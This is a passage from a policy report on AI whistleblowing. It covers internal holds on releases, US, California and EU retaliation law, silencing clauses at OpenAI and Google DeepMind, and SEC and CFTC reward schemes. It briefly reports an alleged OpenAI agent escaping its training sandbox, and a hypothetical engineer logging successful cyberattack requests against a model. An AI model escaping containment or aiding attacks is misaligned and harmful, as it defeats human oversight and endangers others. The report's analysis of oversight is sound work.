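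Short deadlines can make investigations shallow, because an investigator who is running out of time may close a difficult case for lack of evidence. This is a good reason to allow several months to find out who left the test result out of the safety report, which requires interviews and records. The company does not need that answer before it decides whether to release the model, so it can set a separate deadline of a few days for the technical check.

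A provisional hold would postpone the release until the check is complete. However, one mistaken or malicious report could stall a launch, especially if an employee who opposes the release waits until the night before to file it. In a large company, a hold that anyone can impose without screening would be unworkable. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 employees can each trigger a five-day hold, and that each does so wrongly once every five years. The company would face 60 false alarms a year, and the holds would last 300 days in total if they did not overlap. If a technically competent intake officer could dismiss nine in ten of these false alarms within a day without a hold, six holds would remain, lasting 30 days in total.

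The value of the remaining holds depends on how often the reports are correct. For example, if each hold costs $10 million and prevents $200 million of harm when the report is correct, holds are worthwhile overall as long as more than one report in 20 is correct. Companies can estimate the cost of a delay much more easily than the harm it prevents, so they may give the cost too much weight.

A hold also needs an end date. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin criticises a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic had circulated. He says the bill would let the government stop a company from training a model only if it convinced a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and no milder measure would work. The court's order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

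Automatic expiry suits an internal hold, because the company has the model and can probably finish the check in days. It suits a government order less well, because the company controls much of the evidence and benefits if the order expires. Wiblin adds that the draft would bar states from requiring incident reports, which would end SB 53's 15-day and 24-hour reporting requirements.

Companies can also prevent delay by escalating unresolved reports automatically. At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether to send a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under an automatic rule, the engineer's report might reach the committee on 15 March if nobody had resolved it, leaving the directors a week to postpone the release. Managers might then let every minor complaint go to the board, and directors who receive 50 reports before each launch will read few of them carefully. The rule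 would work better if it covered only serious reports that had passed the technical check or that nobody had checked in time.

Automatic escalation to a regulator helps only if the regulator can act. LawAI finds that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. So the state might learn about the flaw the engineer reported a week before launch and still be unable to stop the release.

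Some emergencies leave no time for a report to reach anyone. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during a training run. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If this is accurate, a faster whistleblowing channel would have made no difference, because the company already knew. An automatic stop could have ended the run, as could a reviewer on duty with authority to shut it down immediately.

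## Retaliation: what the law forbids, how a claim is proved and what contracts can silence

An employer can dismiss a whistleblower long before the deadline for responding to her report. The law mostly helps her after the dismissal, by letting her sue, and the company holds much of the evidence she needs.

A retaliation claim usually has four parts:

- a protected disclosure;
- the employer's knowledge, or at least suspicion, that she made it;
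- a harmful act, such as dismissal;
- a causal link between the report and the harmful act.

Employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a report, so the causal link is often the hardest part to prove.

### Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The usual American model for proving the link is section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars publicly traded companies and their contractors from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud or a breach of securities law. The safety engineer with 14 successful attacks in her log could use it only if she worked for such a company and could connect its misleading safety report to fraud, most plausibly on investors. But California's whistleblower laws and the pending federal bill on AI whistleblowers divide the burden of proof the same way.

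The employee must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the employer's action against her, though it need not be the main one. If she succeeds, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This standard is stricter than "more likely than not" but looser than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". If a jury thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway, the company would lose under section 806, even though 60% would be enough for most defences in a civil case.

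But the employee has only 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning about it, to complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, she can take the case to a federal court. According to Gitau and colleagues, the federal AI bill would give an employee six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the important facts, whichever ended later, with a maximum of ten years.

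### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for customers of UBS, a Swiss bank, and had to certify that his reports were independent. Two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to support their business strategies, according to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). He told his supervisor, who told him not to alienate them. UBS fired him in early 2012, about a month after he complained a second time, although the supervisor had recently given him a strong performance review. A jury awarded him $903,300.

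UBS argued that Murray had no evidence that his supervisor bore him ill will. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that it must find "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, holding that an employer who treats a whistleblower worse because of the report breaks the law even without any animosity. A manager who likes the engineer but moves her off the testing team to calm her colleagues has still retaliated.

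Murray did not get his money, because UBS went back to the appeals court with a different objection and won. UBS objected that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. Two of the three Second Circuit judges agreed in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). They reasoned that "tended to" might let jurors find against UBS because whistleblowing often gets people fired, whether or not it got Murray fired. They also reasoned that a report can affect a dismissal without helping to cause it. They gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The report changes how the company goes about the dismissal, but may have nothing to do with the reason for it.

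Murray lost the verdict again, along with $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argued that eight other federal appeals courts used the definition that had lost him the case. The Second Circuit had already replied that only three of the decisions he cited concerned Sarbanes-Oxley. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The meaning of "contributing factor" may therefore still depend on where an employee sues. The Second Circuit's definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but Murray lost because of the judge's wording, and no appeals court had found that UBS fired him for a legitimate reason.

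### When the employer denies knowing who reported

Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not connect with them. But it also makes retaliation harder to prove, because the employer can claim it did not know who made the report.

An employee may not have to prove that the employer knew who had reported. The Department of Labor's rules for section 806 also cover cases where the employer only "suspected" that the employee had done so. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes that an employee has disclosed information or may do so. It can therefore protect someone whom the manager wrongly suspects, such as the engineer's colleagues who had raised the same matter at meetings but reported nothing.

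She still needs evidence that her manager suspected her. He may be 91% sure that she wrote the report, but his suspicion leaves no trace unless he acts on it or tells someone. The best evidence would be a message that names her, or a record that he searched the access logs soon after the report arrived. A court can order the company to hand over such records, but usually only after she has sued. She must also prove that she wrote the report, which means giving up her anonymity. If she has lost the report key, the company may accuse her of claiming someone else's report after it dismissed her.

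Giving her name confidentially to the Compliance team solves only part of this problem. She can then prove that she reported and that Compliance knew. But if Compliance keeps her name confidential, the manager who later dismisses her can truthfully say that nobody told him she had reported.

The people who made the decision may also not have known about the report. During Murray's trial, the jurors asked whether "UBS" meant only the person with the final say or also anyone who had contributed informally, even by thinking "I'm not fighting for him". The judge proposed telling them to consider whether anyone who knew about his report had affected the decision because of it. UBS's lawyer said she would be comfortable with that wording. Under this approach, a company can be liable when a manager arranges a dismissal because of a report, even if the executive who signs it did not know about the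 report.

### The engineer's claim, step by step

Suppose the engineer reports anonymously on Monday 1 March 2027 that releasing the model would break her company's published framework. The company releases it on 22 March. On 2 April her manager stops inviting her to release meetings, and on 14 May the company dismisses her, saying it is cutting three of the testing team's 12 jobs. She sues in California.

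**Protected disclosure.** SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the whistleblower has reported a violation of law to people with authority to investigate it. Section 1102.5 protects her if she had reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred, and the test log gives her reasonable cause. Her report key proves that she wrote the report. If she had written only that the model was dangerous, the company could reply that an attack directed by a human falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

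**Knowledge.** The executive who signed the dismissal had never heard of the report. But the manager who put the employee's name on the list of jobs to cut had written to a colleague on 3 March, "We both know who sent this." Without that message, she would have to rely on his search of the access records to show that he knew, and he might explain the search as routine security.

**Harmful act.** The dismissal clearly qualifies. Her exclusion from the meetings is less certain, because the company could call it a schedule change that didn't affect her pay or job title. Even whether an employee was forced out or resigned can be disputed. IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee Protesting Tech* describes a British claim by a Google DeepMind engineer who argues that his protest was whistleblowing and that the company effectively removed him from his role.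 Google says he resigned.

**Causal link.** The company dismissed her 74 days after her report. A California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days, unless the employer rebuts it. She can also point to the January ratings, which placed her fourth of the 12 testers. The manager's list, written on 20 April, included the people ranked tenth and twelfth but omitted the one ranked eleventh.

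The company must now prove that it would have cut her job anyway. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Murray*, this depends on how the employer would have treated an otherwise identical employee who had not reported. The ratings count heavily against the company. But suppose a plan dated 15 February, two weeks before her report, had already closed all testing on industrial control software, and she was the only person doing it. The company might then win even if the manager was glad to see her go.

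If she also had a claim under section 806, her 180-day deadline would be 29 September for the exclusion from meetings and 10 November for the dismissal. She could lose the earlier claim by waiting for an internal appeal.

### Remedies under each law

The table compares what each side must prove and what the employee can win. The California column combines the general law with SB 53.

| | Section 806 | California | EU directive | Federal bill (not yet law) |
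|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee must show | The report contributed to the harm | The report contributed to the harm | She reported and then suffered harm | The report contributed to the harm |
| Employer must prove | It would have acted the same way anyway | It would have acted the same way anyway | It had justified grounds | It would have acted the same way anyway |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal costs | Damages, injunction, legal fees, fine of up to $10,000 per violation | Interim relief and full compensation, as national law provides | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs |
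| Can a contract remove the protection? | No | No | No | No |

The European Union's whistleblower directive makes causation easiest to prove. Once a reporter has shown that she reported and then suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation. She does not have to prove that the employer knew about her report, so an employer who claims not to have known will probably have to prove it. An anonymous reporter who keeps her report key is therefore better placed under the directive than under section 806. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt California's 90-day presumption, which would bring the federal bill closer to the European rule.

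California's most useful remedy may be the injunction, because it can come early. If there is reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, a court can order it to keep the engineer in her job, or to take her back, while her case continues. The federal bill has no such provision and allows reinstatement only after the employee has won, when her team may have moved on to other models.

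The $10,000 fine matters much less, since a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in that amount about every ten minutes. LawAI expects any deterrence to come from the employee's own lawsuit and the damages she might win. For the federal bill, Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $5 million for a company at that threshold. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison in the worst cases. They argue that managers will fear a personal penalty more than one the company pays. Federal law already allows up to ten years in prison for retaliation, but only against people who give truthful information about a federal offence to law enforcement.

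The federal bill covers people who assist an official investigation, but it does not expressly cover someone who helps a colleague make a report. The tester who showed the log to the product engineer might therefore have no claim if the company punished him for it. The bill also does not expressly protect an employee who refuses an order she reasonably believes to be illegal.

### Losses that a successful claim may not repair

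Much of an AI researcher's pay is in equity that vests, or becomes hers, over several years. If she is dismissed, she normally loses what has not vested. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. They think the bill's double back pay probably includes unvested equity, but courts have often treated such losses as speculative, and one court recently held that stock options are not wages.

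Gitau and colleagues warn against a remedy that covers only 20% to 30% of the harm. Based on their own pay figures, the bill would usually cover more. If the shares kept their value, double back pay calculated on cash pay alone would equal 86% to 112% of the total pay lost. It would cover less of the loss if the shares rose. For example, if half the engineer's pay was in shares and they quadrupled in value during the case, doubling her cash pay would cover only 40% of her loss, and ordinary back pay would cover 20%.

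An employee on a work visa who loses her job can also lose the right to live in the country. Many AI researchers in the United States depend on their employer's sponsorship. Gitau and colleagues would treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation, and would let an employee who makes a credible case stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. The protection has to begin when she complains, because her visa can run out long before a court decides, and winning the claim is little use to her if she has already had to leave.

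The damage to her reputation is harder to repair. The federal bill prohibits blacklisting, and the EU directive also counts negative references and damage to a person's reputation on social media as retaliation. But a rival company that decides not to interview her leaves almost no evidence. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, so two or three such decisions could end her career in that work.

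Murray's case shows how long a retaliation claim can take. UBS had fired him almost 14 years before the Supreme Court declined to revive his jury award in November 2025, and the case was still going back to the trial court. His lawyer said in Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025) that they had first tried the case eight years earlier. This is an extreme example, since few cases reach the Supreme Court, but a company can afford to wait longer than an employee without a salary.

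The odds of success are also hard to estimate. The Department of Labor dismissed about 63% of the first 1,600 section 806 cases, so at most 37% succeeded, and fewer if employees lost or withdrew any of the rest. That figure is a poor guide to a claim today, because the section now also covers subsidiaries. A current success rate could also mislead, because a confidential settlement may give an employee most of what she wanted without counting as a win.

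A dismissal that looks suspicious may be impossible to prove unlawful. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says it dismissed her for unrelated reasons, which she disputes. They argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a warning to the colleagues who remain.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

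Contracts can stop people from reporting in the first place. A confidentiality clause forbids an employee to reveal the company's secrets, and a non-disparagement clause can forbid even criticism based on public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI put both in the exit paperwork that departing staff had to sign to keep their vested equity. According to LawAI, the terms would have barred them from criticizing the company for life. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

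The clause was unusually powerful because it put vested equity at risk. A company usually has to sue to enforce a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI could instead threaten to withhold equity the employee already owned, and she would then have had to sue to recover it.

After journalists reported on the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove them from future agreements. It also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Kokotajlo kept the right to speak more because of the press coverage than because of any whistleblower law.

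LawAI notes that the law behind the episode has not changed. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy, and they sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower for that reason. Employees seldom refuse to sign these agreements, since they usually get them with the rest of the paperwork for a new job.

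### American limits on silencing clauses

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau and colleagues emphasise that the SEC need not show that the agreement stopped anyone from reporting. It can therefore act against a contract's wording even if no employee who signed it has come forward. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC arguing that the company's agreements broke this rule.

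The rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. A company could permit such reports in one sentence and still forbid its staff to talk to a newspaper or an AI safety agency.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. The federal bill would stop an employer from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure, but would not penalise the employer for writing one. Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban modelled on the SEC's rule, because the current bill mainly helps people who already know their rights and are willing to test them.

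The engineer also risks a lawsuit or prosecution if she wrongly discloses trade secrets, which her test log probably contains. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of "reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The engineer has that immunity if she sends the log to California's attorney general as evidence that the company broke its framework, but probably not if she sends it only to warn of a danger that breaks no law.

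None of these American rules protects general criticism in public. In their guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch advised against protecting public disclosure. In later work with Gitau and colleagues, however, they recommend adding this protection to the federal bill for cases where earlier reports have failed, where the danger is imminent and serious, or where official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

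### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Protests over Google DeepMind's military work led to a similar dispute at the company in London in the autumn of 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April, and resigned in October.

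IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, drawing on *The Washington Post*, reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, objected to the non-disparagement clause in September through a formal protected disclosure. He says nothing changed. He left in early October, also over military work. On 21 October Liguori told the BBC that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Kirsch published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it forbade all criticism forever and made no exception for protected disclosures.

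Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had updated its terms for new hires to remove the part that applied after they left.

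This left existing contracts unchanged. The new terms also do not help a new employee who wants to criticise Google while still working there. According to NDTV, current staff want the company to remove the clause from their contracts too. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google responded to the wider criticism by pointing to its internal reporting channels and its policies against retaliation. An internal channel is a poor substitute here, since Kirsch says he had already made a formal disclosure about the clause without result.

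OpenAI went further in 2024 by releasing most former employees from their obligations. In its message of 30 October, Google only promised not to use a right that the contracts still give it. Someone who left and spoke out in reliance on that promise would have a good argument if Google sued her, but an employee who plans to leave in three years cannot be sure that the promise will still stand.

### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

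In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids any term in a worker's agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that the information shows certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and risks to health or safety. The conditions are stricter for telling the press than for telling the employer or a regulator.

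Section 43J voids the clause only as far as it blocks protected disclosures, so other criticism may remain forbidden. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for deploying AI in classified military settings. If he supported this with facts about what Google could not monitor, he might be able to present it as information about a danger to safety. Liguori's resignation letter predicted that the race to deploy AI agents would be "a net evil". A court might well decide that this moral judgement about a whole industry discloses no information.

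An employee has to work out which side of this line she is on before she speaks. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will sue, and that she would have to spend £300,000 on lawyers before a court decided who should pay. Her expected cost is £6,000, with a small risk of ruin, and nearly all the benefit of her warning goes to other people. She may stay silent even if she is fairly sure she would win. An internal promise not to sue makes a lawsuit less likely, but removing the clause from her contract would also spare her from working out whether section 43J applies.

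Liguori and Kirsch spoke publicly despite the clause, but both had resigned first. The two current employees who talked to *The Washington Post* did so anonymously because they feared the company's reaction. One of them said that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google may just have kept using an old template, but an employee who reads the clause cannot tell whether that is the reason it is there.

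## Reporting to regulators: the finance model and its AI counterparts

An employee whose company ignores her concerns can take her evidence to a regulator. American finance has the most developed system for such reports. It gives employees a way to reach independent directors anonymously, and it pays people whose information helps the government win a case. The authorities that now invite reports about AI have set up similar channels for receiving them but do not offer payment.

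### Complaints to the audit committee

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of every company listed on an American stock exchange to set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, internal financial controls and auditing. The audit committee is the group of directors who oversee the company's accounts, and executives cannot sit on it. Employees must be able to complain confidentially and anonymously. The committee can hire its own lawyers and experts at the company's expense.

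Section 301 therefore gives responsibility for complaints to people who do not run the business. California's SB 53 is less strict, since it lets executives run an AI developer's channel as long as the directors see the reports once a quarter. But section 301 sets no deadline for responding to complaints and covers only financial matters. An engineer at Meta or Alphabet, both listed companies, could use it to report that the accounts hid the cost of withdrawing a faulty model, but not that the model was dangerous.

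### How a tip becomes an award

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a reward for people who go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Suppose the safety engineer's company has told investors that its new model refuses all requests for help with cyberattacks. She has logged 14 successful attacks, so this claim appears to have been false. The law against deceiving investors also applies to private companies, so she could tip the SEC even if her employer were not listed.

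1. She submits the tip through the SEC's website or on a paper form. If she wants to stay anonymous and still be eligible for an award, a lawyer has to submit it for her. The lawyer checks who she is and keeps a form that she has signed.
2. SEC staff sort the tip. They may send it to investigators, pass it to another agency or take no action.
3. Investigators who take up the case can demand documents and testimony. She can help by explaining the log and naming witnesses.
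4. If the case ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC publishes a notice, and she has 90 days to claim an award.
5. The staff recommend an award or a denial, which she can contest, and the SEC then issues a final order. She must tell the agency her name before it pays her, but it generally has to keep her name secret.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency denies a whistleblower's award claim if she came forward only after the agency had asked her about the matter, if her information was not original, or if investigators never received or used it.

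Suppose the SEC orders the company to pay $12 million and collects $9 million. Awards in a case must total 10% to 30% of the money collected, so the engineer could receive between $900,000 and $2.7 million. The percentage applies to everything the SEC collects, because the $1 million threshold only determines whether the case qualifies.

She would probably get the full $2.7 million. The SEC presumes that it should pay the maximum award if that would not exceed $5 million and the whistleblower took no part in the wrongdoing, did not delay unreasonably and did not interfere with the company's own reporting system. It can award less if she gave little help. If she had kept the log to herself for two years, the SEC might award 15%, or $1.35 million. She would receive nothing if the SEC had not collected any money. In September 2025 the SEC approved an award to someone who had saved its staff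 significant time, but it paid nothing because it had collected no money in the case.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, also pays 10% to 30%. In September 2026 it adopted the SEC's presumption for smaller awards, and the change took effect on 16 October. The presumption covers cases where the agency collects up to about $16.66 million, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026). The CFTC expects about 82% of successful claims to qualify, and hopes to spend the time it saves on larger cases.

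### Tips, awards and waiting times

Both agencies' fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Agency and fiscal year | Tips received | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, 2024 | About 25,000 | $255 million to 47 people |
| SEC, 2025 | About 27,000 | $60 million to 48 people |
| SEC, 2026 | About 26,000 | $158 million to 65 people |
| CFTC, 2024 | 1,744 | $42 million to 12 people |
| CFTC, 2025 | 1,697 | $4.6 million on three applications |

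The SEC's 2026 figures come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), and the CFTC's tip counts come from Schmitt's *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025* (2026). Most awards concern tips from earlier years, so dividing a year's awards by that year's tips would not give a tip's chance of earning an award.

A few large cases can also greatly change a year's total. After a poor 2025, the CFTC issued ten awards worth more than $150 million between July and September 2026. Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026) reports another 14 recipients in November. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It still finished the year with more recipients than in either of the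 previous two years.

Whistleblower awards will probably be smaller in a few years, because they are a share of what the SEC collects and the agency is now bringing fewer and smaller cases. In fiscal 2026 it brought 348 enforcement actions, 24% fewer than the year before, and obtained orders for $1.095 billion, which Legal 500 calls a historical low. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, is more optimistic about the programme's future and sees strong support for it inside the agency, but thinks the SEC has become stingier.

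The SEC's 2025 report gives no average time for handling a tip or deciding an award claim. The investigation, any litigation, the 90-day period for filing claims and the decision itself can easily take years in total. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential and has no general duty to update the whistleblower on their progress. In Europe, a national authority must normally give the whistleblower feedback within three months.

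### *Digital Realty v. Somers*

Dodd-Frank also protects whistleblowers against retaliation. It offers double back pay and six years or more to sue, while Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley offers ordinary back pay and only 180 days to file a complaint. For several years, courts disagreed about whether Dodd-Frank protected people who had reported only inside their company.

Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a property company that owns data centres. He told senior managers, but not the SEC, that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's protection did not cover him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. Somers had also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

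The ruling gives employees a good reason to contact the SEC before they tell a manager, or on the same day. A person who has done both can use Dodd-Frank even if the company punishes her for the internal report. But many employees report internally first because they trust their colleagues to fix the problem, and *Digital Realty* leaves those people with the weaker remedy. The pending federal AI bill avoids this by protecting reports to a supervisor as it does reports to an agency.

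### Do rewards uncover or deter wrongdoing?

A&O Shearman's *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards* (2026) puts the CFTC's awards since 2014 at more than $580 million, in cases that produced over $5.1 billion in sanctions. Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Awards Only Two Whistleblowers in FY 2025* cites the agency's figure that 42% of its enforcement matters involve whistleblowers. These figures do not show how much the awards add to enforcement, because the agency might have managed without the whistleblower in some matters, and some people would have reported without an award.

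A comparison between industries suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. In a 2010 study of alleged frauds at large American companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% in other industries. In health care, the False Claims Act often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

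Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier of experimental evidence, which also found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. It is harder to establish whether rewards deter wrongdoing, because frauds that were never committed can't be counted. In theory, a manager will be less inclined to commit fraud if he knows that any of 40 colleagues could earn millions by exposing him.

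Money might weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, and Wallmeier found conflicting experiments on this. Real whistleblowers seem to keep those reasons. A study that Beri and Baker also cite found that integrity, justice and altruism were the three main motives of people who had brought False Claims Act cases against drug companies, even though the law offered them 15% to 25% of the money recovered.

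### Weak tips

Rewards attract weak tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that two people sent about 14,000 in 2024 and 7,000 in 2023, while everyone else sent about 11,000 each year. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in 2025, more than five times as many as it paid. It can permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims, and it barred five that year.

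Beri and Baker reply that false tips matter only if they succeed. If a regulator often fined innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the law, because obeying it would no longer protect them from fines. A false tip that the staff throw away does no such harm. Beri and Baker are right about deterrence, but they underrate the work of sorting tips. They cite an estimate that 30 to 50 SEC employees sift tens of thousands of tips a year. With 25,000 tips, each employee would have 500 to 830 to read, and a good tip may have to wait while they read the others.

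Chatbots may be increasing the number of tips regulators receive. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers attribute a surge of tips to AI, though they expect some to become "compelling" cases. An office for AI dangers would probably face the same surge, and its staff would need more technical knowledge to tell a real test log from an invented one.

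### Do rewards draw reports away from companies?

Companies object that rewards give employees a reason to bypass them. Neither agency requires employees to report internally first. Mondaq's *CFTC Whistleblower Developments Put Internal Reporting And Investigation Response In Focus* (2026) therefore advises companies to check that their internal channels produce prompt and credible answers.

To encourage internal reporting, the SEC may raise the award of a whistleblower who used the company's channel. If she goes to the SEC within 120 days of her internal report, it treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day she reported internally. She can therefore give the company almost four months to respond without losing her place to a colleague. Waiting much longer could reduce her award, since the SEC cut eight awards in fiscal 2025 for unreasonable delay.

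Bypassing the company can do more harm in an AI case than in a fraud case. The SEC can recover stolen money years later, but only the company can postpone an AI release that is three weeks away. A reward scheme for AI should pay engineers who tell the company first at least as much as those who go straight to the regulator. It should also not adopt the rule in *Digital Realty*, which limits Dodd-Frank's retaliation protection to people who have reported to the SEC.

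### Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker wrote their study to help governments design a reward programme for AI whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, relying mostly on interviews and press reports. Where the sources did not settle a question, the study gives a range.

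Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure counts none of the unclear cases as retaliation, and the higher figure counts all of them. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of the whistleblowers, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% but helped the careers of 17% to 30%.

Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker warn that this figure is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, because a named person makes a better news story and so is more likely to appear on a list of famous cases. All four gave their information to journalists or WikiLeaks, so the sample contains no example of an anonymous tip to a regulator. The study's recommendation of such tips rests instead on the general argument that an employer cannot punish someone it cannot identify.

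The sample has a second bias, more important for the recommendations, because it includes only people who succeeded in exposing something. Without the people who failed or kept quiet, nobody can tell from these cases whether money, anonymity or legal protection makes success more likely. Money partly motivated at least 27% of the whistleblowers, but only four used a legal process that could have paid them.

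Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. An AI whistleblower office should:

- pay a large share of the sanction, and the sanction should exceed what the company gained by breaking the law;
- ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face violence;
- accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and secure its own computers;
- have enough staff and money to process tips well;
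- publicise itself, show that it is effective, and advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause.

The proposal for advice may be the most useful one for the safety engineer. Before reporting, she could ask whether an attack directed by a human counts as a catastrophic risk, instead of finding out in court.

Beri and Baker also suggest that people such as auditors might not need the full reward, because finding violations is already their job. An AI law should be careful with that exception, because safety engineers and outside evaluators are also paid to find faults and are the most likely to have the evidence.

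### The European AI Office

Three public authorities now have channels that AI insiders can use, and the European AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. Since August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, acting through the office, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself. The Commission can also require safeguards and, if necessary, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

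The office could therefore repeat the safety engineer's tests and act on the result. It would not have to wait for a disaster, because the Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks in advance. But it may not be able to do much in three weeks, because an evaluation takes time to arrange and the company can contest the findings.

The AI Office can question the engineer and answer her through its anonymous inbox. It is less clear that she can insist on an answer, because the whistleblower directive sets deadlines for member states' authorities, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission.

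### California's Attorney General

California's Attorney General can investigate a breach of SB 53 and ask a court to impose a fine. His November lawsuit against OpenAI suggests he is also willing to use older laws. But he cannot on his own authority order a developer to change a model, and he has no clear mandate over a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Covered employees may report such a danger to a federal authority, but LawAI finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

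The Attorney General's office answers the state's whistleblower hotline and mainly refers callers to whichever agency seems appropriate, so an engineer's explanation of a test log may go through two offices before it reaches anyone who understands it. LawAI recommends that the state acquire specialised expertise.

SB 53 also protects a whistleblower's identity less when she reports to the state than when she reports within her company. LawAI finds no requirement that reports to the Attorney General be anonymous or confidential, so a careful engineer might report through a lawyer who withholds her name. The Attorney General also does not have to send her the monthly updates that the company must provide.

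### New York's Attorney General

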